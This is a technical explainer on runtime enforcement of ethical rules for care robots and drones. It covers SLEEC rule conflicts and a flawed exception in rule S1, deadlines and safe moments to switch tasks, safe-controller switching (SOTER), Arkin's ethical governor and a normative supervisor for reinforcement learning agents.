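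De Sanctis and colleagues present invariants as a design-time check and do not specify what the robot should do if one fails on the ward. A failed invariant shows that two obligations are incompatible, but not which one to drop. If the server sent both, the executor would receive opposite tasks, and the door's position might depend on which task ran last. If the server instead stopped with an error, the enforcer would receive no obligations, and the robot would carry on under its ordinary software without any of the rules, including the one that protects medical data.

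A safer response would be to withhold the two incompatible obligations, send the rest and tell a nurse. Doing nothing is usually acceptable when the conflict concerns a door, but in ALMI's case it would mean failing to report a fire, so developers would have to choose a response for each conflict.

### Rule S1 in a warm room

Rule S1 covers starting a training session. It has one exception for a patient who cares about privacy and another for a room so warm that the robot should ask to keep the door open. Its last exception, mentioned earlier as a probable slip, reads "unless permission was not asked in which case do nothing".

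If a patient is ready and cares about privacy, the room is at 28°C, and nobody has asked her about the door yet, all three exceptions hold, so the last one applies and the robot does nothing. Because it does not ask, permission remains "not asked", and the next evaluation gives the same result. The two companion rules, S1a for a patient who agrees and S1b for one who refuses, apply only after somebody has asked. Unless a nurse or the robot's ordinary software asks her, the patient gets no greeting and no session.

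Deleting the word "not" from the exception would solve this:

| State of the request | Rules as printed | Rules without "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has asked | Do nothing | Ask for permission |
| The patient agreed | Greet and begin; ask again | Greet and begin |
| The patient refused | Close the door and alert the nurse; ask again | Close the door and alert the nurse |

GSSI Robotics' *Enforcing Ethics at Runtime in Autonomous Systems* also prints S1 with the "not", so the written rule is faulty. However, De Sanctis and colleagues print the model's code only for S2, and whoever programmed S1 may have coded the condition correctly.

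The rules have a smaller problem even without "not". S1b applies if somebody has asked and the patient "does not agree". If the software stores agreement as a single true-or-false value that starts as false, a patient who is still thinking counts as having refused. The robot would ask, then immediately close the door and call the nurse. A separate condition that records whether she has answered would prevent this.

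The usual checks could easily miss the fault in S1. The faulty wording remained after interviews with four experts, even though the team had revised this exception in response to their comments. Random simulation sets "permission asked" to true in some runs, so the clause about asking appears to work. On a real ward, this condition normally becomes true only if the robot asks, which the simulator does not model. Test cases would also miss the fault if their expected results came from the same faulty rule.

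A solver like the one in LEGOS-SLEEC could find the fault if its input also included the requirements that the robot must be able to request permission and that permission counts as requested only after the robot has requested it. The solver would then find no course of events in which the robot follows S1 and requests permission.

### Ranking rules by priority

Rule authors can also decide in advance which rule the robot should break when it cannot follow them all. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) describes such a method, which Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, where they worked. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule *r* assigns every possible outcome *x* a number *r*(*x*) that measures how badly the outcome violates the rule, with zero for full compliance. For a speed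 limit of 45 km/h, the number could be how long the car spends above 45.

Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if every rule that *x* violates more than *y* is outweighed by a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less. For example, a car may cross a double line to avoid a collision if the rule against collisions ranks higher. Even if every outcome violates some rule, the car can still choose one that no other outcome beats.

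In ALMI's conflict, for example, suppose the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1. The fire call is due by minute 3, but the ban lasts until minute 4.

| Outcome | Violation of R2 (minutes late) | Violation of R3 (1 if the call breaks the ban) |
|---|---|---|
| Call at minute 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Call just after minute 4 | Just over 1 | 0 |
| Never call | Very large | 0 |

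The robot calls at minute 1 if R2 ranks higher, and just after minute 4 if R3 does. If neither ranks above the other, the rulebook allows either outcome. Censi and colleagues regard this freedom as useful when the people writing the rulebook would accept both. The rulebook still excludes never calling, because that violates R2 more than calling just after minute 4 does, and violates R3 no less.

How a rule measures violations matters as much as its rank. Suppose R3 counted the minutes left in the ban when the robot called. With R2 ranked higher, the best outcome would be a call at minute 3, which is still on time and leaves only one minute of the ban. The robot would let a fire burn for two more minutes to score better on the less important rule.

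SLEEC rules allow exceptions within a rule but do not rank one rule against another. They can therefore leave the robot with no compliant action, but a checker can report this to the rule writers before deployment. A fully ranked rulebook always yields a preference, even in conflicts nobody noticed, so its writers may decide whether a refusal takes priority over responding to a fire without ever realizing it. Such a rulebook also requires software to predict and compare outcomes, which the care robot's enforcer does not do.

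### Changing the rules while the robot works

Uploading a new runtime model while the robot works replaces the rules but not the rest of the enforcement subsystem. If a new rule tests whether a visitor has a cough, somebody also has to give the monitor a way to detect coughing. If the rule requires the robot to offer a face mask, the executor needs a task for that.

De Sanctis and colleagues intend revised rules to go back through formal specification and analysis before the upload. Which faults can appear depends on the change:

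- Adding a rule can create conflicts, redundancy and over-restrictiveness. It cannot allow a harm that the earlier rules prevented.
- Removing a rule can allow such a harm. It can also expose a conflict, for example if the rule kept the robot out of bathrooms and two others conflict only there.
- Changing an exception can have any of these effects.

Adding a tenth rule to the care robot's nine creates only nine new pairs to check, but checking the whole set together has to be done again from the start. For rulebooks, Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule preserves all earlier strict preferences if the new rule ranks below every other. A minor comfort preference can be added this way, but a new privacy law would have to rank much higher and could reverse earlier choices.

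Developers may also have to recheck the robot's design when a rule changes. The ALMI paper describes a design in which the robot delays an emergency call because it is busy fetching ingredients. It makes the call five minutes after the fall, and model checking shows that this breaks the four-minute limit. A design that took three minutes would pass, but if the centre later shortened the limit to two minutes, the same robot would fail even though its software had not changed.

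An upload can also happen while a deadline is running. Under S5, for example, the robot may have five minutes to wake a patient before it must alert the nurse. If someone replaces the model during that time, the developers need to have decided whether the old deadline still applies. Changing models between sessions avoids most such cases.

In De Sanctis and colleagues' description, SLEEC experts write and refine the rules, while an administrator sets the configuration and inspects the logs. They do not assign anyone to approve changes or describe a way for the server to reject an unchecked model. A hospital would want both, because anyone who can reach the upload address could replace S3 with a rule that shares every patient's data. It would also need a record of which version was running when, so that staff could establish afterwards why the robot did something.

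### Legal limits and personal preferences

A nurse should probably be able to change how the robot greets people, but not whether it needs consent to share their data. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) borrow a similar distinction from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. "Hard ethics" consists of the limits that law, regulation and safety impose. "Soft ethics" covers the choices within those limits, where several actions may be defensible.

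Autili and colleagues give the example of a drone that monitors the environment. It must always obey aviation rules, but it also has to balance the quality of its data against disturbance to wildlife and the privacy of people living nearby. The acceptable level of disturbance may vary with the season, and the acceptable level of privacy with the place. They argue that designers cannot settle all this in advance and should instead specify how the system will learn people's preferences, update them and stay within the hard limits. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not present a working system.

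The boundary between the hard and soft categories has to be decided. Autili and colleagues treat the drone's privacy trade-offs as soft, but data protection law makes some privacy requirements hard. In the care robot's rules, consent in S3 is clearly hard, and a preference for silence during exercise is soft. The refusal of food between meals in S4 is more difficult to classify, because the patient's diet is a medical matter but what she eats is also her own choice.

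De Sanctis and colleagues are not entirely consistent about whether SLEEC rules can reflect individual preferences. In their conference paper on the firefighting drone, they write that the rules reflect socially recognised values and do not encode individual preferences. In their longer paper on the care robot, they suggest that staff could update the rules to suit individual users' values and preferences.

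The care robot's rules already contain a safer option than editing rules, which is to treat the patient's preferences as conditions. S1 tests whether the patient cares about privacy, and S2a tests whether she prefers to exercise in silence. She can change her mind without anyone editing a rule. Checking the rules for every combination of conditions also covers every patient. With five yes-or-no preferences, one rule set covers 32 personal profiles.

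This works only for anticipated preferences. If a patient doesn't want the robot to encourage her in front of her family, no existing condition covers this, so somebody has to write a new exception and repeat the checks.

### Negotiation between robots

Different people's preferences can also conflict. For example, two care robots might reach a narrow corridor at the same time, one bringing lunch to a patient who hates to be kept waiting and the other accompanying a patient who finds crowded spaces distressing. Each robot may be following its own rules, but neither rule set determines which should go first.

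RobEthiChor, a system by Memon, Filippone and colleagues, lets robots negotiate in such cases. Each robot represents its user's ethical preferences, takes account of the context and tries to reach an agreement with the other. The team tested the system on pairs of real robots competing for a resource. The robots reached an agreement in more than 73% of the scenarios, after 0.67 seconds on average. This is about nine times as long as the care robot's enforcement subsystem takes to produce an obligation, but fast enough for a negotiation in a corridor.

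However, the robots did not agree in up to 27% of the scenarios. A centre would need a fallback for those cases, such as letting the robot with the more urgent task go first, and would have to check the fallback like any other rule.

An agreement may also be unfair to people who had no part in it. Autili and colleagues point out that the process itself raises ethical questions, such as who takes part, how the system represents those who cannot, and what information the parties disclose. In the corridor, one robot might win the argument by revealing that its patient is anxious. S3 would not prevent this if the software doesn't treat anxiety as medical data or doesn't count another robot as a person requesting that data.

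## Turning obligations into robot tasks

The enforcer's output lists capabilities the robot must use, such as alerting the nurse, but contains no instructions for the motors, loudspeaker or network connection. The executor therefore has to turn each obligation into tasks and get the robot's own software to perform them.

### From an obligation to an action

Suppose a patient stops her squats early, gets encouragement and then reports that her knee hurts. Rule S2 now requires the robot to tell her that the session is suspended and to alert the nurse. The obligations pass through three pieces of software, two in the executor and one in the robot:

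1. The obligation processor translates each obligation into a sequence of tasks. "Tell her the session is suspended" might become clearing the exercise from the tablet, showing a message and speaking a sentence.
2. The effector module requests these tasks through the interfaces that the robot offers. Despite its name, it does not drive any motors.
3. The behaviour manager puts the new tasks ahead of those it had already planned and sends them to the programs that handle low-level execution.

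De Sanctis and colleagues combined the built-in functions of the humanoid robot ARI into "presentation modules", one for each obligation, such as greeting the user or displaying an exercise. The executor starts a module by publishing a message to a ROS topic. Developers would have to write new mappings and communication code for a different robot, but they could keep the same rules as long as it had the same capabilities.

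The mapping settles some things that the rules leave open. S2 joins its two obligations with AND, which doesn't specify an order. Alerting the nurse first makes sense because she needs time to arrive. If an obligation involves moving around, such as closing a door, the robot's own planner has to find the route. Obligations not to act, such as withholding data, give the executor no task to request.

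### When the robot fails or refuses

The enforcement subsystem decides what the robot must do but relies on the robot's own software to do it. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and list a robot's failure to fulfil its obligations among the cases in which its behaviour is ethically unacceptable and cannot be brought back within the rules.

The behaviour manager should let obligations override planned tasks but not safety functions. For example, rule S1b requires the robot to close the door and alert the nurse when a patient in an overheated room does not want the door left open. If someone is standing in the doorway, the collision-avoidance software should stop the robot from closing the door. The robot can still alert the nurse, and should report that the door is open.

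To handle such cases, the executor needs to receive the outcome of each task. Publishing to a topic, as on ARI, does not by itself provide this. A ROS 2 action would report whether the robot accepted the task and how the task ended. Neither of the team's papers describes a way to report a failed task to the enforcer.

The monitoring loop may not correct the failure either. If the loudspeaker breaks just as the robot should encourage a patient, and she keeps standing still, none of the conditions change, so the enforcer doesn't run again and the robot never retries. The executor could instead wait for a result, try once more, then show the message on the tablet and, if that fails too, contact the staff. The message to staff should bypass the behaviour manager, which couldn't send it if it had crashed.

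### Waiting for a safe moment

A robot cannot always switch tasks immediately. De Sanctis and colleagues require it to be in a quiescent state, a stable state in which change is safe, before its behaviour changes. They cite a 1990 article by Kramer and Magee on changing software while it runs. The ethical rules determine whether the robot's behaviour ought to change, not whether it can change safely at that moment, so a robot can have an urgent obligation when switching tasks would be dangerous.

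A robot stronger than ARI might hold a patient upright during an exercise. If her knee gives way, the robot has to suspend the session and alert the nurse. If it carries out "suspend" by relaxing its arms, the patient falls. If it waits for a quiescent state before doing anything, it may wait forever, because the patient can't stand without support and the nurse who could take over hasn't been alerted.

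The solution is to treat the tasks separately. Sending a message doesn't use the robot's arms, so the robot can alert the nurse immediately while still holding the patient. It can also tell the patient what is happening. Only letting go has to wait until the patient is seated or the nurse is supporting her weight.

Carrying hot food raises a similar problem. A robot that stops in the corridor with a bowl of soup may spill it if it brakes hard, and it should put the soup down before starting a task that needs its hands. Developers also have to decide what happens to the interrupted delivery, because a behaviour manager that discards the old task leaves the robot holding the soup with no plan for it.

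De Sanctis and colleagues don't specify which component checks for quiescence or how long it may wait. Any deadline in a rule has to allow for this wait:

*time to reach a quiescent state + travel time + time to do the task ≤ deadline*

If the robot needs 90 seconds to put down a tray and two minutes to reach a sleeping patient, a five-minute deadline leaves 90 seconds to wake her. GSSI Robotics lists timing feasibility among the design-time checks, but this check requires travel times and task durations, which the rules do not contain.

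### Five minutes to wake a patient

At mealtime, rule S5 requires the robot to wake a sleeping patient gently within five minutes or else alert the nurse. Suppose lunch starts at 12:30 and the patient is in light sleep.

| Time | What happens | What the executor should do |
|---|---|---|
| 12:30 | The enforcer outputs the obligation, its deadline and its fallback | Start a five-minute timer and request the waking task |
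| 12:31 | The robot reaches her bed and speaks softly | Keep the timer running |
| Before 12:35, if she wakes | The monitor sets "sleeping" to false, and the enforcer outputs a reminder to eat | Stop the timer and request the reminder |
| 12:35, if she is still asleep | The deadline passes | Request the nurse alert |

The executor must not stop the timer just because the robot has finished its waking task. If it did, and she slept through the robot's soft speech at 12:31, the robot would report success and nobody would call the nurse. The obligation is met only when she is awake, which only the monitor can establish. In SLEEC@run.time, the components share current conditions over the same messaging system as obligations, so developers could have the executor check that she is awake before it stops the timer.

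Her condition can also change before the deadline. If she enters REM sleep at 12:33, S5 instead requires the robot to let her sleep and inform the nurse. The executor has to cancel the waking task as well as the timer, or the robot may keep trying to wake her.

The executor should keep an obligation's original deadline when an unrelated change, such as a visitor's request for data, makes the enforcer output the same obligation again.

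A deadline can also outlast the rule's scope. If the patient falls asleep at 12:58, the robot has until 1:03 to wake her, but S5 stops applying when mealtime ends at 1:00. If the executor cancels the timer for that reason, nobody learns that she has missed lunch.

The care robot's notation allows only one action after OTHERWISE, and that action can't have its own time limit. If the nurse doesn't respond, S5 has no further step. The SLEEC domain-specific language does allow nested responses, according to *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024), so a rule could set a deadline for the nurse alert and then fall back on calling a physician.

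### A change during the one-minute rest

Under S2, a patient who has finished her squats rests for a minute before the robot shows the next exercise. The notation doesn't specify what happens if her situation changes during that minute. The executor could show the exercise anyway, check the condition once when the minute ends, or require it to have held throughout.

| Event, counted from the start of the rest | Show it regardless | Check at the end | Require a full minute |
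|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor asks for data at 20 seconds | Shown at 60 seconds | Shown at 60 seconds | Shown at 60 seconds |
| She starts exercising at 40 seconds and continues | Interrupts her at 60 seconds | Not shown | Not shown |
| She exercises from 20 to 30 seconds, then rests | Shown after 30 seconds' rest | Shown after 30 seconds' rest | Shown at 90 seconds |
| Training time ends at 45 seconds | Shown at 60 seconds | Not shown | Not shown |

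Requiring a full minute best fits the purpose of a rest. To do this, the executor would restart its timer only when the obligation's condition becomes false and then true again.

De Sanctis and colleagues have not tested these choices on the humanoid because the ARI prototype does not implement time constraints. The S2 demonstration on ARI is therefore evidence that the robot can select and perform the right obligation, but not that it can meet a deadline. The team plans to add a component that uses the waiting and timeout functions of the robot's ROS-based platform.

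### Temporal enforcers

Drones face the same problem on a much shorter timescale. *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, by de Niza, Andersson and Moreno, uses the example of a drone that must stay inside a fenced area. A "logical enforcer" checks each movement command and replaces an unsafe one. But if the drone's software gets stuck and sends no command, the logical enforcer has nothing to check, and the drone may drift out of the area. A "temporal enforcer" therefore issues a simple safe command, such as hovering, just before the deadline.

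Software for such machines consists of tasks that repeat at fixed intervals and share a processor. If task *i* needs at most *Cᵢ* of processor time in every interval *Tᵢ*, and tasks with shorter intervals have priority, a classic result guarantees that all of them finish on time when

*C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + ... + Cₙ/Tₙ ≤ 0.69*

For example, three tasks that need 20 milliseconds in every 100, 30 in every 200 and 60 in every 300 together use 55% of the processor, so they meet the condition. The guarantee fails if a task runs longer than its stated maximum, because it can then delay the others and miss its own deadline.

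The operating system pauses any task that uses up its time budget, which protects the other tasks. But the paused task produces no output, so de Niza and colleagues increase its budget from *C* to *C + E*. If the task hasn't finished after time *C*, the temporal enforcer uses the reserved time *E* to send the safe command.

The original task may finish later and produce a command based on old sensor data, so developers have to decide whether to use or discard that command. A care robot has the same problem if it finishes planning how to wake a patient after the patient has already got up.

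The team tested both enforcers on a small drone that a person steered with a game controller. The logical enforcer used a general-purpose solver whose running time the team could not guarantee. When the solver took too long, the temporal enforcer kept the drone inside the area. The team does not report how often this happened, but the test shows that a component added for safety can itself miss a deadline.

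The enforcer in SLEEC@run.time could also stall, and the robot would have trouble detecting this because the executor normally receives no message when no obligation applies. A watchdog, a program that checks for a regular signal from another program and reacts if it stops, could solve this. The ROS 2 Safety-Critical Working Group publishes a library of software watchdogs. The care robot's watchdog would have to run on the robot itself, since one on the external workstation could not reach the robot if the Wi-Fi failed.

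Choosing the safe command is harder for a care robot than for a drone. Standing still is usually safe, but not while the robot is lowering a patient into a chair. The nurse alert in S5 resembles a temporal enforcer's output, except that the robot sends it after the deadline. If the centre wanted the nurse to know by 12:35, the robot would have to send the alert slightly earlier.

### Switching to a safe controller

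A robot can also switch to different software when danger approaches. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework for this, based on the older Simplex architecture. The framework pairs an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody has proved safe, with a simpler controller that has been verified as safe. A decision module chooses between them at regular intervals.

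The module uses two sets of states. The "safe" set contains every state that the robot is allowed to be in, and the "safer" set lies well inside it. The switching rule is:

```
IF the safe controller is active AND the state is in the safer set
   THEN switch to the advanced controller
IF the advanced controller is active AND any possible commands
   could take the robot out of the safe set within 2Δ
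   THEN switch to the safe controller
OTHERWISE change nothing
```

The module looks 2Δ ahead because its next check is up to Δ away, and the safe controller may then need another Δ to act. The gap between the two sets prevents the robot from switching back and forth at the boundary.

Take a robot that delivers meals at up to 1 metre per second and needs half a metre to brake from that speed. Its safe set would include only states in which it can still brake before an obstacle. If Δ is 0.1 seconds, the robot can travel 0.2 metres in 2Δ, so at full speed the safe controller takes over when the obstacle is less than 0.7 metres away. It brakes and backs off. If the safer set starts at one metre, the advanced controller takes over again there. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

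Desai and colleagues prove that the robot never leaves the safe set if it meets four conditions. The robot must start safely, the controllers must run often enough, the safe controller must keep the robot in the safe set while that controller is active, and no commands can move the robot from the safer set to outside the safe set within 2Δ. The advanced controller could be a neural network, because the proof doesn't depend on how it works. The proof assumes accurate information about the robot's state, and the drone in their case study flew among fixed, known obstacles without wind.

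Unlike the executor in SLEEC@run.time, SOTER doesn't rely on the software it overrides to comply, because it disables the advanced controller's output. But this works only if the safe controller can do everything the situation requires, and waking someone gently, unlike braking, is too complex to verify.

SOTER also requires the safe controller to bring the robot from every safe state into the safer set within a finite time, which would help with quiescence. For the robot holding a patient upright, developers could build a safe controller that lowers her into a chair, after which the robot can change tasks. They would still need to set a specific time limit and account for the patient's unpredictable movements, which are much harder to model than a wall.

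A robot with several safe controllers also needs an order of priority. In *SOTER on ROS* (2020), two simulated delivery robots have separate monitors for collisions, leaving the permitted area and low battery. If more than one monitor detects a problem, avoiding a collision comes first, then staying in the area, then recharging. The developers set this order by hand. The care robot's executor needs a similar order when several obligations arrive together, so that, for example, it alerts a nurse before encouraging someone to exercise.

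### Building the exceptions into the task

CO-SLEEC puts a rule's alternatives inside the robot's tasks, so it doesn't have to override the tasks from outside. It uses methods and layers, two notions from context-oriented programming. A method is a named piece of a program that does one job, and a layer is a set of alternative versions of methods that the program can switch on or off. Casadei and colleagues give the following mapping, shown here with their version of the curtain rule.

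| Part of the SLEEC rule | Context-oriented programming | Curtain example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Event that causes a method call | The user asks for open curtains |
| Base rule's obligation | Base version of the method | Open them |
| Hedge clause | Layer | One layer for "undressed", one for "distressed" |
| Hedge clause's condition | Runtime context | Whether the user is undressed |
| Hedge clause's obligation | The layer's version of the method | Refuse and explain why |
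| Evaluation of the rule | Layer activation | The "undressed" layer becomes active |
| Occurrence of the trigger | Call to the version in the active layer | She asks, and the robot refuses |

In ROS, the Context Listener node monitors the conditions and, when they change, has the software evaluate the relevant rules. The COP Layer Manager then activates the matching layers. Each task is a ROS node with a default behaviour and one variant for each exception. When the trigger occurs, the task runs the variant for the active layer, or the default if no layer is active.

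In context-oriented programming, several layers can be active at once, and Salvaneschi and colleagues explain that the program searches the most recently activated one first. The robot's response could then depend on which condition changed last. CO-SLEEC prevents this within a rule by allowing at most one active layer per rule.

The formal definition of the active layer follows the nested reading of "unless", but the accompanying text describes the active layer as the last clause whose condition holds. The two give different results for this version of the curtain rule, in which the robot must warn a distressed user before opening the curtains. If the user is both dressed and distressed, the robot opens them without a warning under the formal definition but must warn her first under the description in the text.

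CO-SLEEC has an advantage for physical tasks. The developer who writes the code for supporting a patient can also write the variant for a painful knee and make sure that the robot lowers her before letting go. An external executor can call only the tasks that the robot's interface offers. The layer is also already active when the trigger occurs, so the robot doesn't have to wait for another program to compute the obligation.

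The program selects a variant when it calls a method, so it normally switches variants between calls. This can keep a movement from being interrupted, but can also delay a necessary change. If the user starts undressing while the curtains are opening, the running method will finish opening them unless the developer has added a check. Dividing the task into shorter methods would give the robot more chances to switch.

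The main drawback is that developers need access to the robot's task code, which a manufacturer may not provide. They also have to write and install a new variant whenever an exception requires new behaviour. With SLEEC@run.time, staff can upload a revised rule without changing the tasks if the robot already has the necessary capabilities. An external executor can also use another part of the robot when one task fails, whereas a crash in a CO-SLEEC task disables the default and all its variants.

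Casadei and colleagues report no experiments, and their mapping doesn't include delays or deadlines. A developer could write a timer into a variant, but the problems with S5 would remain. If the "sleeping" layer switches off while the robot is waking the patient, something still has to cancel the timer inside the running method, and if the method crashes, another program has to call the nurse.

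## Adding duties compared with blocking actions

The executor has no task to request for the rule "do not share the patient's data", because the robot complies by not sharing the data. If the robot's planner is about to send the patient's readings, something has to block that action.

### Two forms of intervention

A layer that adds duties looks at the current conditions and outputs tasks. It needs no information about what the robot was going to do. A layer that blocks actions waits until the robot proposes something and checks the proposal against the conditions. It then lets the action through, drops it or puts another in its place. With *c* for the conditions and *a* for the proposed action, the two forms are:

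- Adding: *c* → a set of tasks
- Blocking: (*c*, *a*) → *a*, or nothing, or a replacement for *a*

SLEEC@run.time adds duties rather than blocking actions. Its enforcer receives conditions, and De Sanctis and colleagues describe no step in which the robot submits a planned action for approval.

| Situation | A layer that only adds | A layer that only blocks |
|---|---|---|
| A patient is in pain and the robot has no plan to do anything | Alerts the nurse | Does nothing, because the robot has proposed nothing |
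| A visitor asks for readings without consent, and the robot is about to send them | Explains the refusal, but the readings may still go out | Stops the readings, but explains nothing unless it can substitute an explanation |
| The layer crashes | The robot carries on without the duties | The robot can do anything or nothing, depending on how the developers set it up |

Several of the care robot's rules both block an action and add a duty. S3 requires the robot to withhold the data and explain why, and S5 requires it to inform the nurse and let a patient in REM sleep keep sleeping.

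### "Do not" and "do nothing"

Four clauses in the nine rules describe some kind of inaction. S3 has "do not share data", S5 has "do not wake up the user", and S1 and S2a each end in "do nothing". Despite the similar wording, "do nothing" only means that the rule adds no duty, so the robot's ordinary software can still act.

This matters for S2a, which requires the robot to encourage a tired patient unless she prefers to exercise in silence. If she does, the rule outputs nothing. But De Sanctis and colleagues list spoken feedback and encouragement during training among the robot's ordinary capabilities, so the robot could still encourage a patient who has asked for silence, even if the enforcer followed S2a perfectly. To prevent this, the rule would have to forbid encouragement, and some mechanism would have to make the robot's ordinary software obey the ban.

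The same problem arises in S5 at mealtimes, when the robot's ordinary software gives diet reminders. The enforcer may correctly output "do not wake the user" and "inform the nurse" while the ordinary software still speaks its reminder beside the bed.

### What happens to "do not share"

De Sanctis and colleagues print the model's code for only two rules, S2 and a firefighting drone rule that appears in their conference paper. Neither rule contains a prohibition, so the printed code doesn't show how the software treats "do not share".

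If the programmers gave the prohibition an entry of its own in the model's output, the executor receives it and has to do something with it. There are three obvious possibilities:

- The executor requests no task for it. The visitor gets an explanation, and whether he also gets the readings depends on the planner.
- The executor asks the behaviour manager to cancel any task that shares data. This works if the task is still waiting and the behaviour manager accepts cancellations.
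- The executor switches the sharing function off. This also stops later attempts, but something has to switch it on again, and the executor receives no message when a prohibition merely lapses.

Under the first design, the behaviour manager might happen to prevent the disclosure. According to De Sanctis and colleagues, it executes the enforcer's tasks by overriding tasks it had planned earlier. If "overriding" means cancelling the earlier tasks, the robot explains why the visitor can't have the readings and doesn't send them. If it means postponing them, the robot gives the explanation and then sends the readings anyway. Even cancellation works only if the obligation arrives before the data is sent. The subsystem took between 63 and 104 milliseconds to deliver an obligation in the main tests, so ordinary software that answered within 50 milliseconds would already have sent the data.

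The tests don't show which of these possibilities is correct. De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 cases with randomly assigned conditions, and the obligations matched the expected ones in all of them. But the program that ran the tests also stood in for the robot's perception and actuators. It recorded the tasks it received and had no planner of its own producing other actions. The result is good evidence that the enforcer computes the right obligations, but not that a prohibition stops a robot that was about to break it. The demonstration on the humanoid robot ARI didn't test this either, because it used S2, which contains no prohibitions.

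### Stopping the readings

One repair keeps the design that adds duties but lets only the executor, not the planner, start the sharing function. S3's base rule already makes "share the data" an obligation when an authorised person asks and the patient has consented. That obligation would also serve as permission to share. If the enforcer crashes or answers late, nobody gets any data. This protects privacy but could deny a physician readings that are needed urgently.

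CO-SLEEC achieves a similar effect in a different way. A request for data calls one method, and when consent is missing, the active variant of that method refuses the request and the variant that shares data does not run. This prevents sharing as long as no other task in the robot sends data separately.

The other repair is a real blocking layer, placed where messages leave the planner. Nothing in Abstract State Machines prevents this. The enforcement framework from which De Sanctis and colleagues took their architecture puts its enforcer around the system as a proxy, and researchers have used the same ASMETA tools to correct the output of pre-trained driving agents on a simulated highway. For the care robot, the model would need the proposed action as an additional input:

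```
IF the proposed action is "share data"
   AND NOT (the patient consented AND the person is authorised)
THEN replace it with "explain why"
```

At the speeds measured so far, the planner would have to wait about a tenth of a second per request for the answer, which is short enough not to bother someone asking for a glucose reading.

Recognising the action is the harder problem. A filter can easily intercept a command named "share data", but if it checks only that command, the robot can still show a chart on its tablet or answer "How is she today?" with "Her sugar is a little low". Blocking access to the medical record would prevent all of these disclosures, but the monitor needs the glucose data for S4 and S5. "Do not wake the user" is even harder to enforce, because no command is called "wake". Whether a spoken reminder wakes somebody depends on the volume, the distance and the sleeper,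 so a filter would have to predict the action's effect.

A broad filter also blocks actions it should allow. Suppose the developers forbid the robot to send any medical information without consent, and a patient who has not consented is at risk of hypoglycaemia. The filter blocks the alert to the nurse because it contains medical information. Exempting the enforcer's own tasks would let the alert through, but then the filter would not catch a mistake in an added duty. It seems better to run every task through the filter and write the exception for emergencies into the prohibition, where a lawyer can see it.

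### The ethical governor

The original idea in this field was to block actions. Arkin and colleagues' ethical governor, named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within set limits, sat between an armed robot's controller and its actuators. Whenever the controller proposed lethal force, the governor checked the proposal and could block it, a step its designers called a second opinion.

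It worked in two stages. In the first, it gathered evidence: it turned data from perception, the mission plan and the proposed action into logical statements, such as "the target is close to a cultural landmark". In the second, it checked these against a list of constraints. Some were prohibitions, drawn from the laws of war or the rules of the mission, and others were obligations to act. The test was:

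```
IF any active prohibition applies THEN block
ELSE IF no active obligation applies THEN block
ELSE look for the least harmful way to act, and block if none is acceptable
```

When the governor blocked an action, it substituted the null response: the robot did not use force and continued its mission. The governor also reported which constraint had failed, so that the planner could find another course and the human operator knew what had happened. Without that report, the planner would probably propose the same action again if its situation hadn't changed.

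The second line of the test is stricter than anything in the care robot's rules, because an action that breaks no prohibition still fails if nothing requires it. S3 doesn't stop the care robot from reading a patient's glucose level aloud unasked, but that disclosure would fail the governor's test because no obligation required it. It would be absurd to apply the test to everything a care robot does, since the robot couldn't greet a patient without an obligation to do so. The governor applied it only to lethal force, and a care robot could reserve it for a few irreversible actions, such as disclosing medical data.

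Each constraint was a record of its type (prohibition or obligation), its source, whether it was active, a short and a full description in words, and its logical formula. The check did not use the descriptions, but they let the governor give the operator a reason. The care robot's "explain why" would benefit from something similar. The design also separated the laws of war from the rules for a single mission, and changing the laws required permission from two people. The description of the care robot's upload procedure includes no such protection for S3.

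Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the governor on a simulated aircraft. For the test, they set the controller to attack any enemy it identified. In one scenario, it found a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The soldiers were inside the permitted area, but the prohibition on attacking cultural property applied, so the governor blocked the attack and reported the reason. In the other, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The attack itself was not prohibited, and an obligation applied to it, so the governor searched for a way to carry it out that would spare both buildings. It found one and permitted it, although the people in the taxi might die.

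In the second scenario, the amount of harm the governor permitted came from a table that set the importance of the target against the expected damage. Arkin and colleagues call the table's values hypothetical. Someone has to set those values before the governor can apply them.

Two simulated scenarios show that the mechanism runs, but they give no error rate, and the design assumes that the robot can identify people accurately enough. The design handles doubt about identity cautiously by making a target ineligible if certainty is below a set level. But missing information can prevent a prohibition from applying. The prohibition about landmarks applies only if the statement "close to a cultural landmark" is present, so if the cemetery is missing from the map, the governor moves on to the obligations. A care robot would have the same problem if its prohibition depended on the statement "this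 person is unauthorised".

Arkin later worked on a version of the governor for Parkinson's care. The disease can stiffen a patient's face, so a caregiver may wrongly think the patient is bored or hostile. The robot observes the two of them together, and the governor makes it step in when the exchange crosses a limit, for example when somebody starts shouting. The military governor could only stop or alter what the controller proposed, but this one starts an action that nothing else had planned, so it adds duties as the care robot's enforcer does.

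### A supervisor for agents that learn

The care robot's developers wrote its ordinary software, but a reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and nobody writes down what it will do in each situation. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, points out that such methods handle complex environments well but don't guarantee what the agent has learned, including whether it would deliberately break a norm. The lack of a guarantee makes an outside check attractive.

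Neufeld and colleagues built a "normative supervisor" for such agents. At each step, it translates the current state and the norms into a defeasible theory, a set of rules that other rules can override. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from a theory, then determines which available actions comply with the norms. The supervisor removes the rest, and the agent picks the most rewarding action that remains. They tested it on an agent playing a "vegan" version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player must not eat ghosts.

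Imagine the same supervisor on a care robot that has learned to please people who ask it questions. A visitor wants a patient's readings, and she hasn't consented. (The values are invented.)

| Available action | Learned value | Norms broken |
|---|---|---|
| Send the readings | 10 | The ban on sharing; the duty to explain |
| Explain the refusal | 6 | None |
| Say nothing | 2 | The duty to explain |

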